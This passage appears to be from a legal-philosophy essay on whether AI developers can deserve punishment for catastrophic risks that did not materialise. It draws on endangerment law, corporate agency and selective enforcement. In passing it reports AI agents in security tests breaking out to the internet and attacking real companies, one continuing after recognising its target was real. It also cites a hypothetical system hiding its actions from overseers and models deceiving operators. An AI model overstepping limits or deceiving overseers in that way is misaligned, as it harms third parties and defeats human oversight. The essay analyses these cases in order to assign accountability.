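The guideline's harm table also has no level above death. A company that might kill one worker and a company that might kill 100,000 people start in the same column, although the judge can increase the second company's fine because it endangered more people.

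A case about Faltec, a car parts manufacturer near Newcastle, shows how hard it can be to decide how likely a harm was. Bacteria built up in one of its cooling towers, and five people caught Legionnaires' disease, but none died. According to Crimeline's *Faltec Europe Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2019), the statistics suggested that at most 0.04% of people exposed to such an outbreak would die, but that 10% to 15% of those who fell ill would. With five people ill, the chance of at least one death was therefore between 41% and 56%. The trial judge decided that the likelihood of harm was high, and thought it lucky that nobody had died.

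The judge fined Faltec £800,000 for the outbreaks and another £800,000 for an unrelated explosion. The Court of Appeal cut the total to £1.18 million. 2 Hare Court (2019), a set of barristers' chambers, reported that the court left the explosion fine unchanged, so the fine for the outbreaks must have fallen to £380,000. According to SHP Online, a health and safety publication, the appeal court required the likelihood of harm to be proved to the criminal standard and said that judges could not rely on impressions instead of evidence.

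*Faltec* supports Weil's argument because it shows that a court will punish a company for exposing each person to at most a 0.04% risk of death. But that is up to 16,000 times the one-in-40-million risk that each person bore in the clinical trial example, and the figures in *Faltec* came from past outbreaks. A British judge sentencing an AI developer would have no such figures, but would still have to be sure of the likelihood of harm before fining the developer for it.

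### Whether a small chance can be substantial

American prosecutors would have to prove recklessness as well as danger. Pennsylvania and New Jersey closely follow the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, which first requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

If "substantial" refers only to probability, the 0.2% chance in Weil's example is far below the 10% that Cahill suggested might be enough. But Robinson describes a sliding scale, on which the less likely a harm is, the more serious it must be for the law to make the risk criminal. A 10% chance of killing one person equals 0.1 expected deaths, and the 200 expected deaths in Weil's example are 2,000 times as many.

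The sliding scale seems the more sensible reading. If the operator of a nuclear plant knew it had a 0.2% chance of melting down this year and kept it running to save money, most people would call that reckless, even though the probability is low.

However, the scale cannot rely on multiplying probability by harm when the probability is very small. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to eight expected deaths, which would make it worse than certainly killing seven. No jury could distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from no risk. Courts would need a minimum probability, which the code's definition does not include. Robinson complains more generally that codes of this type define a culpable state of mind without specifying which risks people may not take.

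The answer also depends on the offence. Ordinary reckless endangerment concerns danger to "another person", and each person's chance of death was one in 40 million, a smaller risk than people accept whenever they cross a road. Even if a prosecutor could add everyone's risk together, the chance that the catastrophe would kill anyone was only 0.2%, which is hard to describe as the "grave risk of death" that New York requires for the felony. The catastrophe offences fit better because they are about widespread harm.

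New Jersey's offence might be the easiest to prove. A system with a 0.2% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster could be much more likely to seriously injure five people, for example by interfering with a hospital or a power grid. The prosecutor could concentrate on that smaller disaster, for which there might be better evidence. A conviction would then show that the developer had recklessly endangered people, but it would not establish the larger risk, which is the one Weil wants developers to pay for.

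### Whether the benefits justify the risk

Taking a substantial risk is not reckless if the benefits justify it. Robinson gives the example of dynamite, whose dangers may be acceptable for building a hospital but not for entertaining an explosives club. AI developers would compare their work to building the hospital, and could point to new medicines and other useful products.

But a jury should consider what the public gained from this particular risk, rather than from AI in general. Suppose the company in the clinical trial could have cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% by testing its system for another six months. The delay would have removed $1 billion of expected harm. If the public would have lost only $300 million from getting the drug later, the drug's benefits do not justify the earlier release, though they might if the loss would have been $3 billion.

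Four nonprofits that filed a lawsuit in November 2026 take a harder line, arguing that no testing now available would be enough because developers do not understand the inner workings of their systems and so cannot protect the public from them. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that incomplete understanding does not rule out meaningful control. Nobody can predict the behaviour of aircraft or drugs with complete certainty either, and society permits them because people can assess and manage the risks.

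This is a fair criticism of inferring recklessness from ignorance, but drug companies have to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it. An AI developer making this comparison would need evidence that its tests and safeguards were good enough for the danger. If the developer's own tests had shown that the system sometimes deceived its operators, and the developer had released it without fixing the problem, the comparison with medicine would count against the developer.

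Taking an unjustified risk is reckless only if it departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do. The government's attitude may matter here, because a developer could say that it did what the government wanted. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, while becoming more open to guardrails. Robinson's own draft code would go further and exempt risks that people commonly take and that the community generally considers lawful. Selling AI systems is common, but it is less clear whether the public would consider it lawful to sell one that its developer believed had a 0.2% chance of killing 100,000 people.

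### What developers' own warnings prove

Conscious disregard is usually hard to prove because defendants rarely announce that they know their work is dangerous, but AI executives have been saying this about their own work for years. The nonprofits' lawsuit relies heavily on the executives' warnings, although it is not a criminal case and does not ask for damages.

The consumer group Public Citizen and other plaintiffs sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. They allege a public nuisance and want an injunction under California's unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks and systems that can escape their developers' control. The injunction would stop the companies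 from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of the lawsuit, Hetzscholdt reports. No court had ruled on the case as of 13 November.

A judge could grant an injunction without convicting anyone or deciding what penalty a near miss deserves. But the plaintiffs accuse the companies of knowingly creating catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Some of their evidence would also interest a prosecutor.

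Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". In an amended securities filing dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. This is close to Weil's definition of an uninsurable risk.

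These statements would make it very hard for either company to claim that it had never considered the possibility of catastrophe, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular release. Altman made his prediction before OpenAI had released any models. Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including what other companies, governments and criminals do with it. The securities filing describes how large a disaster could be rather than how likely it is, and companies selling shares have good reason to mention even unlikely dangers.

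A prosecutor would do better with evidence about the system itself, such as a failed test or an engineer's message urging the company to wait. Earlier incidents would help too. After July 2026, OpenAI could not say it didn't know its models might escape from a test and attack another company. A second escape would look far more reckless than the first if OpenAI had done little in between. In *Faltec*, the trial judge increased the fine partly because safety inspectors had warned the company about its pipes and water treatment in 2012 and 2013.

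New Jersey's jury instructions let jurors infer what a defendant knew from its conduct and the circumstances, even without a confession. Those circumstances include any precautions the defendant took, as they did in the marijuana grower's case. A company that warns of a risk and then acts on the warning has not obviously disregarded that risk.

The same facts can often support both the prosecution and the defense. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI afterwards said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A prosecutor could call the pause an admission that the models were dangerous, while OpenAI could call it proof that it took the danger seriously.

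If courts gave much weight to general warnings, executives would stop making them, and the public would know less about the dangers. Ramakrishnan noticed a similar problem with safety tests. Recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so a developer that thought AI was harmless would not be reckless, however foolish that belief was. It would make little sense to punish Anthropic and acquit a competitor that ran the same risk without ever thinking about it. British law largely avoids this problem, because an employer that exposes people to a risk it could reasonably have prevented is guilty whether or not it knew about it.

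### Fixed penalties

Endangerment law reduces the role of luck. Birch, the company whose dangerous system happened to injure nobody, could be guilty of risking a catastrophe, and so could each of the ten identical developers. But prosecutors would probably learn about the danger only after an incident. Florida's attorney general, for example, has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University.

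A criminal jury, unlike Weil's, would not have to estimate the risk exactly. If every juror thought that even the lowest expert estimate, a 0.02% chance of killing 100,000 people, was far too high, they could agree beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial without deciding which expert was right.

But a penalty that can be set without an exact probability cannot rise in proportion to it. In Pennsylvania, someone who recklessly risks a catastrophe faces up to seven years in prison, whether the chance was 0.2% or 50%. The maximum for recklessly causing one is ten years, so the penalty for the risk is 70% of the penalty for the harm. Weil would charge a developer only 0.2% of the harm for a 0.2% risk. Even so, the $2 billion charge in his example is more than a hundred times the £10 million at the top of the British guideline's highest range.

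The grades of offenses also do not rise steadily with the size of the disaster. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly killing one person is a more serious crime than recklessly causing a catastrophe, presumably because a prosecutor could add a manslaughter charge for each person who died. The drafters were sorting offenders into a few broad classes and did not need to estimate how much harm a disaster would do.

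Weil's supporters can reply that these penalties are too low for AI, since legislators wrote them with fires and floods in mind and a £10 million fine would hardly deter a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That may well be true, but it is an argument from deterrence. Anyone who uses endangerment law to show that developers deserve punishment for a catastrophe that did not happen must also accept that law's limits. In America, these include proof of recklessness beyond reasonable doubt and a maximum penalty fixed in advance. Even if a developer deserved a £10 million fine, nearly all of Weil's $2 billion would need another justification.

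## Whether a company can deserve punishment

Courts fine companies for endangering people, but a retributivist still has to ask whether a company can deserve the fine. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that punishment was for people who had abused their free will, and that a corporation therefore could not commit a crime. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that punished companies for undercutting fixed railroad prices. *Two ways to think about the punishment of corporations* (Alschuler, 2009) calls that ruling "a giant step backwards". American courts went on to convict companies of many other crimes. According to *A response to the critics of corporate criminal liability* (Beale, 2009), most American scholars of criminal and corporate law had by 2009 opposed the practice for more than fifty years.

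### The case for corporate agency

People deserve blame only if they could understand what they were doing and could have done something else, which is why courts do not punish infants. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) sets out three conditions for being a responsible agent. The agent must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement. It must have the information it needs, or reasonable access to it. It must also have a free choice and control over what it does. A guard dog pursues goals, but it cannot judge right from wrong, so nobody holds it morally responsible.

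An AI developer seems to meet all three conditions. Its safety policy may forbid releasing any model that poses more than a certain risk, it can run tests to find out whether a model does, and it can delay the release. But a sceptic will say that only the people who work there do any of this.

The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s and 1980s that a company has an "internal decision structure", made up of an organisation chart that sets out who decides what and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. If an executive approves a model's release under those rules, the company has released it for its own reasons, such as a policy of launching before its rivals, even if the executive privately thinks the policy foolish. If she instead leaks the model from her laptop to impress a friend, only she has acted.

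List and Philip Pettit went further in their 2011 book *Group Agency* and argued that a group can hold a judgement that none of its members holds. Their standard example is a court with three judges, but a company's board works equally well. Suppose a developer's rules require the board to vote on three questions and to release a model if a majority answers yes to each.

| | Are the tests good enough? | Would monitoring catch a failure? | Do the benefits justify the remaining risk? | Should we release it? |
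|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a company's three directors vote on three separate questions about whether to release a model, and the board's rules require release if a majority answers yes to each. Each director answers no to a different question, and so thinks the company should hold the model back. But every question gets two yes votes, so the board releases the model. If the release is reckless, it is hard to attribute the recklessness to any one director, because none of them favoured the release.

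One objection is that the directors can foresee the result of the votes. Director A could stop the release by voting no on the tests, whatever she thought of them, and all three could agree to change the rules. If they let the release go ahead, each of them is to blame. List replies that the problem does not depend on this procedure, because any group that decides several connected questions democratically and wants consistent answers must sometimes depart from what most of its members think. The example is also more convincing for a large company, where testers, security staff and product managers might each answer one question without seeing the other answers.

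List also argues that social scientists cannot explain what companies do without treating them as having beliefs and goals, which is some reason to think that companies really have them. But his definition of an agent is so broad that it covers a thermostat, which represents the temperature of a room and acts to change it. The argument therefore does little to show that a company can deserve blame. That depends on whether its procedures let it make moral judgements and act on them, and List accepts that some companies' procedures might not. He suggests that the law should license powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they have such procedures.

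### The case against

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, has long argued that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with their own body. In his view, a company has neither a mind nor a body, so the people in it are responsible for everything it does. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he argues that a company's intentions are only "as if" intentions, and that a central argument for corporate agency rests on a mistake about wholes and parts. A choir can be loud even if no singer in it is, but the choir is not an additional singer. Similarly, a board's decision to release a model may differ from every director's opinion without the board having a mind of its own.

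That is a fair reply to anyone who infers a separate mind from the voting table. It is less effective against List, who requires only that the company process information and respond to reasons. He thinks companies have no experiences, and concludes that they do not matter for their own sake and can have rights only where those rights serve people's interests.

This conclusion is a problem for retributivism, because if nothing that happens to a company matters for the company's own sake, it is unclear how a fine could give the company what it deserves. A retributivist might reply that punishment consists of taking something away, whether or not the loss hurts, just as a fine still punishes a millionaire who barely notices it. But things can go well or badly for a millionaire, whereas if a company loses $2 billion, only people can be worse off as a result.

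Hasnas's central claim in *The Forlorn Hope* (2022) is that companies cannot be punished, even if we assume for the sake of argument that they can be morally responsible. He points out that dead people can be responsible for what they did, but it is too late to punish them. When a court fines a company, the cost falls on customers through higher prices, employees through lower pay or lost jobs, or shareholders through a lower share price. Hasnas compares this to punishing parents to discourage teenage crime, which might work but would still punish people who had done nothing wrong.

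Alschuler compares corporate punishment to two medieval practices. Blaming a company as if it were a person reminds him of deodand, the law under which an object or animal that killed somebody was forfeit to the English Crown. In one case, a jury condemned a cart, a wagon, their loads and the horses. Fining a company to make its members watch one another reminds him of frankpledge, under which ten men answered for one another's households and all ten paid a fine if a criminal escaped from any one household. He considers frankpledge the less ridiculous of the two because it at least served a purpose.

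### Shareholders and employees

Suppose a court orders a developer worth $50 billion to pay $2 billion, as in Weil's clinical trial example. The company loses 4% of its value, so a retired teacher with $1,000 of its shares loses $40, though she had never heard of the clinical trial and could not have stopped it. If the court also divides the award by a 10% chance of a near miss, the award rises to $20 billion and she loses $400.

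The usual reply is that shareholders take the profits when a gamble succeeds, so they have little reason to complain about paying when it fails. They can also pay less for their shares. If investors know that a company has a 10% chance of owing $20 billion, they should value it at about $2 billion less. The teacher would then buy her shares at a discount of about 4%, compensating her in advance for the risk. Limited liability also protects her from losing more than she invested.

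A buyer of shares can demand a discount for the risk of a penalty only if she knows about that risk, and developers seldom publish everything they learn from their safety tests. An investor who held the shares while the company was cutting corners, and sold them before the near miss, would keep the profit and leave the buyer to bear the penalty. Even if the market priced the risk perfectly, this would show only that the penalty was fair to shareholders, not that they deserved it. Similarly, someone who buys a cheap house on a flood plain does not deserve a flood, even though she has no complaint against her neighbours when one comes.

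Some shareholders have more influence than the teacher. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Behind the Corporate Curtain Shareholders Not So Innocent* says that large institutional investors can control companies but seldom do. One of them, State Street, holds about 10,000 stocks and has little financial reason to watch each closely. Higher penalties might change that. This is a good argument for giving investors a reason to pay attention, but it would be a stretch to call a fund manager reckless for not reading one developer's test results.

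Employees have a stronger complaint, because many of them cannot spread their risks as investors do. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had more than 28,000 employees before prosecutors indicted it in 2002. Its clients left, and Hasnas reports that by the time of its conviction it had about 200 people, who remained to process claims. The fine was only $500,000, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Weil's charge would not involve an indictment, but a developer that had to pay $20 billion would probably cut jobs, and it might lay off an engineer who had argued against the release as readily as the executive who overruled her.

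Defenders of corporate punishment point out that ordinary punishment hurts innocent people too, since a burglar's children suffer when he goes to prison. Hasnas answers that a court regrets the harm to the children and would avoid it if it could, whereas a fine on a company is aimed at people who did nothing wrong. But the fine is aimed at those people only if the company is not an agent in its own right, which leaves the court nobody else to punish. If the company is an agent, the fine is aimed at the company, and the shareholders' losses are a side effect like the children's suffering. The complaint about innocent shareholders therefore cannot settle whether companies deserve punishment, because it assumes that companies are not agents.

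### Whose awareness is the company's

Recklessness requires someone to be aware of a risk and take it anyway. Suppose a tester discovers that a model sometimes deceives its operators and reports this to her manager. He misunderstands the finding and tells the executives that testing is complete, and one of them approves the release. None of the three was reckless, because the tester did not approve the release, the executive did not know about the risk, and the manager was careless at most.

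American law attributes crimes to companies under a broad rule called respondeat superior, or "let the master answer". If an employee commits a crime in the course of their work, at least partly to benefit the company, the company is guilty too, even if it had forbidden the conduct and tried hard to prevent it. English law is narrower and requires a senior manager to have committed the crime while acting within the scope of their authority. American courts are similarly divided over punitive damages. Some require senior management to have been involved, while others hold the company responsible for any employee's malice.

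The company in the example could not be convicted under any of these rules, because nobody who worked there was reckless. Some American courts have addressed such cases with a doctrine of collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. Under that doctrine, the company knew about the deception and released the model anyway.

A retributivist should hesitate to accept this, because the doctrine combines the tester's knowledge with the executive's decision when nobody actually weighed the risk and decided it was worth taking. Under List's conditions, a company can be responsible if it had reasonable access to the information, and this one did, since the report was in its files. But failing to use information that was easily available is usually negligence. It would be closer to recklessness if the executives had designed the reporting system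 to keep bad news away from themselves, or had told testers not to write it down.

Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fire in the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. That would have made the executives reckless as individuals, so the jury could have convicted Ford without combining what different people knew.

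### Treating an AI's conduct as the company's

When an AI system deceives patients or hacks into another company, there may be no employee whose crime a court could attribute to the developer. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would address this by extending respondeat superior to machines. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from its conduct, that conduct would count as the company's, much as an employee's does. Courts could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

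Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this an elegant repair but objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove and that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt. In the Hugging Face incident, investigators found that around 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack, but all of them were working in the same faulty test environment, so a defence lawyer could argue that this was a single repeated mistake rather than a pattern.

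Diamantis's proposal is also hard to reconcile with desert. In Weil's clinical trial, the system hid what it was doing from its human overseers. If its conduct was the company's conduct, the company deceived itself. Treating the two as the same may be a useful legal fiction for making the company pay its victims, but it gives a retributivist no reason to think the company was dishonest. *Artificial Guilt?* raises a similar difficulty, since an AI system's unpredictability may shield its developer from laws that require knowledge or intent.

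Jones Walker, a law firm, describes an argument by Gervais and Nay that the difficulty of attributing intent to something without a mind disappears "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically". Courts already attribute intent to companies, which have no minds, so they could do the same for AI agents. This is probably right about what courts can do, but if the law attributes intent to a company because doing so is useful, the attribution is not evidence that the company deserves punishment.

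Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, proposes a new offence based on the British crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence could cover systems that escape during testing. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

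An advantage of the offence is that the court would judge the company by things that belong to it as a whole, such as its testing programme, its rules for approving releases and its safety team's budget. These can be good or bad even though no single employee owns them. The court would also not need to decide what the AI system intended or which employee knew what.

Slabe's argument would not justify Weil's charge, because the offence requires actual harm and would punish the developer for failing to prevent that harm. The clinical trial company might be guilty because of its patients' injuries, but the 0.2% chance of catastrophe would not be part of the crime. A near miss that fell below the harm threshold would not be a crime. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would be acquitted, though Weil would charge it under strict liability. Slabe sympathises with strict liability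 in tort but thinks that convicting careful companies would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses.

Slabe also defends corporate convictions by saying that they affect the people behind the legal fiction, putting shareholders' money and officers' careers at risk. Hasnas would agree that convictions do this and would object to them for that reason.

### The retribution gap and the liability of officers

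In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people want to punish whoever caused it. If a robot caused it, the robot cannot deserve punishment, and its makers and users may not have been culpable enough to deserve it either. People then want to punish someone even though nobody deserves it, and Danaher warned that they might look for scapegoats.

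A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and instead charged the backup driver, who was distracted by a streaming device. She deserved some blame, since watching the road was her job. But she had not designed the car, and blaming her did not settle whether its designers deserved any blame.

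After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List uses the case to motivate his theory, but he cautions that an undesirable gap in responsibility does not prove that holding the company responsible can fill it, because there may sometimes be more harm than blame. Hasnas goes further in *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, arguing that corporate responsibility achieves nothing useful that other means cannot.

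The gap gives little support to Weil's charge in any case. The public would demand retribution most strongly after a catastrophe, but the charge applies when no catastrophe has happened, and few people may then feel that anyone must suffer.

Punishing executives avoids the question of whether a company can deserve punishment. An executive who read the tester's report and released the model anyway may be reckless herself, and a prosecutor could charge her with endangerment. The case against her is harder to make if she never saw the report.

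In two food and drug safety cases, the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of company presidents for what their employees had done, without requiring proof that the presidents had committed the violation themselves or known about it. The company in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) had shipped mislabelled drugs, and the one in *United States v. Park* (1975) was a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse. Under these rulings, a corporate officer is guilty if he had the authority to prevent the violation and did not, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

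Critics object that this revives frankpledge. Sepinwall (2014) defends the doctrine in *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility*, but acknowledges that it challenges the traditional view that guilt requires personal wrongdoing and a guilty mind. The doctrine is easier to tolerate when the penalty is small. Park's fine was $250, and Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Sending an AI executive to prison for years on the same basis would be much harder to justify, and no executive could pay $2 billion.

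Civil penalties are another possibility. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, suggests in *Crime and the Corporation* that courts impose non-criminal sanctions on a convicted company's senior managers, because they are best placed to change its behavior and the current system deters them least. Florida has already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*. In a separate criminal investigation, the state is examining whether OpenAI itself bears responsibility for the shooting at Florida State University. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT about weapons, timing and location beforehand.

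### If companies cannot deserve punishment

If Velasquez or Hasnas is right, no company deserves punishment for risking a catastrophe, even if its entire board knew the danger and didn't care. The directors might deserve prison, but the company could not deserve the $2 billion charge.

If the charge were a price rather than a punishment, however, Hasnas's argument would not rule it out. He accepts that tort law may make employers pay for harm their employees do, because tort law does not aim to punish and employers can influence how their employees behave. He even lists "potentially massive punitive damages" among the incentives that would still discourage wrongdoing if companies faced no criminal liability. His argument about innocent shareholders should count against those damages if they really are a punishment, but not if they are a way of making a company bear the cost of its activities.

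Alschuler's advice to judges also makes the penalty more like a price than a punishment. If companies must face criminal penalties, he thinks judges should aim for a level of monitoring that prevents more harm than it costs, and that a company with a suitable compliance programme should have a defence. Weil's formula has a similar aim, though it would still make a company pay even if its programme had been sound.

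If French and List are right, a company can deserve punishment, but the amount should depend on how it reached its decision. A developer whose board read the warnings and ignored them would deserve more punishment than one whose managers misunderstood an ambiguous test. Under Weil's formula, both would pay the same amount if they should have estimated the same risk. Someone who thinks only people can deserve punishment could still accept that payment and ask a prosecutor to find out who had read the warnings.

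## Singling out one developer for a risk the whole industry runs

A developer that deserves to pay may still object that its competitors deserve it just as much. Several companies build similar systems and take similar risks, but under Weil's scheme a company pays only if its system injures somebody who notices the injury, can trace it to the company and is willing to sue. The only developer that ever pays could therefore be the most careful one in the industry.

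### Intrusions at other companies

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one case, a model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Meta admitted to an intrusion on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed three more in September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

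In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The test machines should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that a single testing firm, Irregular, had confirmed that the same issue was behind breaches at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI's agent had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

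Four companies relied on the same supplier's faulty tests, which supports the objection. But their models behaved differently. Google's model stopped once it had reached a real company, Sabin reported, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. When Anthropic later simulated one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If one company's models differ this much, a court cannot assume that rival companies run equal risks.

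Incident counts offer little basis for singling out one developer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's reports on its new models and three were in an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend heavily on how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

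### Whether the guilty can complain that others escaped

Philosophers have debated whether unequal punishment wrongs a guilty person, mostly in connection with the death penalty. Ernest van den Haag, who defended capital punishment, held that guilt is personal. In his view, a murderer who deserves execution deserves it no less because another murderer escaped, so he cannot complain about the inequality. By the same reasoning, a developer that deserves to pay $2 billion cannot object that its competitors paid nothing, even if they ran equal risks.

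Stephen Nathanson disagreed. He imagined a teacher who warns a class that anyone who plagiarises will fail, and then fails one plagiarist but passes others. The student who failed got what the teacher had promised, but Nathanson thought she still had a complaint, because the teacher had not based the choice of whom to fail on what the students deserved.

Both views have some merit, and much depends on why the other developers escaped punishment. A police officer who sees five speeding cars and can stop only one does not treat that driver unjustly. If the officer could stop all five but tickets only the driver whose bumper sticker annoys him, she has a legitimate grievance, even though she was speeding. A developer whose near miss gave a court evidence against it is like the one driver the officer could stop.

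Singling out one developer is harder to defend when the choice depends on whether the victim sues. A victim may stay out of court because it does business with the developer, cannot afford lawyers or prefers to settle quietly. None of these reasons makes the developer less guilty or its system harder to examine.

Van den Haag's argument also applies only to deserved punishment, so it does not justify raising the award from $2 billion to $20 billion to make up for the companies that escape punishment.

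American courts have largely sided with van den Haag. David Wayte wrote to the government that he would not register for the military draft. Hundreds of thousands of other men had failed to register, but the government at first prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by somebody else. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court let his prosecution go ahead. Wayte had to show that the government had chosen him because of his protest, not just that officials knew their policy would mostly catch protesters.

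Such a motive is very hard to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles showed that all 24 similar cases closed by the federal public defender's office in 1991 involved black defendants. The Supreme Court would not even order the prosecutors to hand over their records, because the defendants had no evidence that prosecutors had spared comparable people of other races.

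An AI developer facing a public charge would therefore need evidence that officials had spared similar companies and had picked it for a forbidden reason, such as its criticism of the government. The defence would not help against private plaintiffs, because it limits only what the state may do. But these decisions rest partly on judges' reluctance to second-guess prosecutors, who have to choose among many cases. They show that unequal enforcement is usually lawful, not that it is fair.

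### "If we stopped, others would do it anyway"

A developer might also say that holding back would have achieved nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal the lunch of one of 100 unarmed villagers, a bowl of 100 beans. Later the bandits develop scruples, and each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers end up just as hungry.

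Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who, instead of each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans, each take a single bean from every one of a hundred villagers. He concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if that share is imperceptible. Spreading out the theft lets the bandits feel better about it but doesn't make it any less wrong.

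A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, but the chance of one can be divided among developers. If five developers each run an independent 0.2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.996%. If one of them stops, it falls to about 0.798%. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, that developer was adding about $1.98 billion of expected harm. It would have added $2 billion as the only company in the industry, so the fact that others run the same risk is a very poor excuse.

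The excuse is better if a competitor would have taken the developer's place. If its customers would all have moved to a rival that then released an equally dangerous system, stopping would have removed no risk. Glover warned that people who make this argument often overlook side effects, such as the example they set. A leading AI company that delayed a release might make it easier for its rivals to delay theirs, or for a government to require them to.

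A retributivist will judge the developer by the risk it chose to take, even if somebody else would have taken the same risk. Similarly, a hired killer cannot defend himself by proving that his client had a second killer ready. It would be hard to criticise the release by its consequences alone if somebody else would have taken the same risk anyway and the release really had no side effects.

If all five developers could truthfully say that a rival would have replaced them, the excuse would also have the odd result that none owed anything for the $10 billion of expected harm they created together. Charging each of them for the whole industry's risk would be just as odd, since they would then owe $50 billion in total. Weil's formula avoids both mistakes by charging each developer for the risk from its own deployment, which is $2 billion before any adjustment for the chance of a near miss.

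A developer can also increase the risk from other companies' systems. *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) gives the example of a company that releases information about its model, which helps slower rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to move faster with less caution. Weil thinks holding the company liable for the resulting harm would be neither appropriate nor feasible. So a developer may add more risk than it would be held liable for.

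If every competitor faces the same charge, the claim that a rival would step in also becomes less plausible, because the rival would have to pay for the risk too, though the claim remains plausible for competitors abroad. Weil concedes that strict liability rules might drive AI development to countries without them, and that judgments are hard to enforce against foreign companies with few assets where the injury occurred. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

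### Spreading the charge across the industry

Courts have sometimes made a whole industry share the cost of an injury. Judith Sindell had a bladder tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not tell which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue a group of manufacturers that had supplied a substantial share of the market. A company with 30% of the market would pay 30% of her damages, unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

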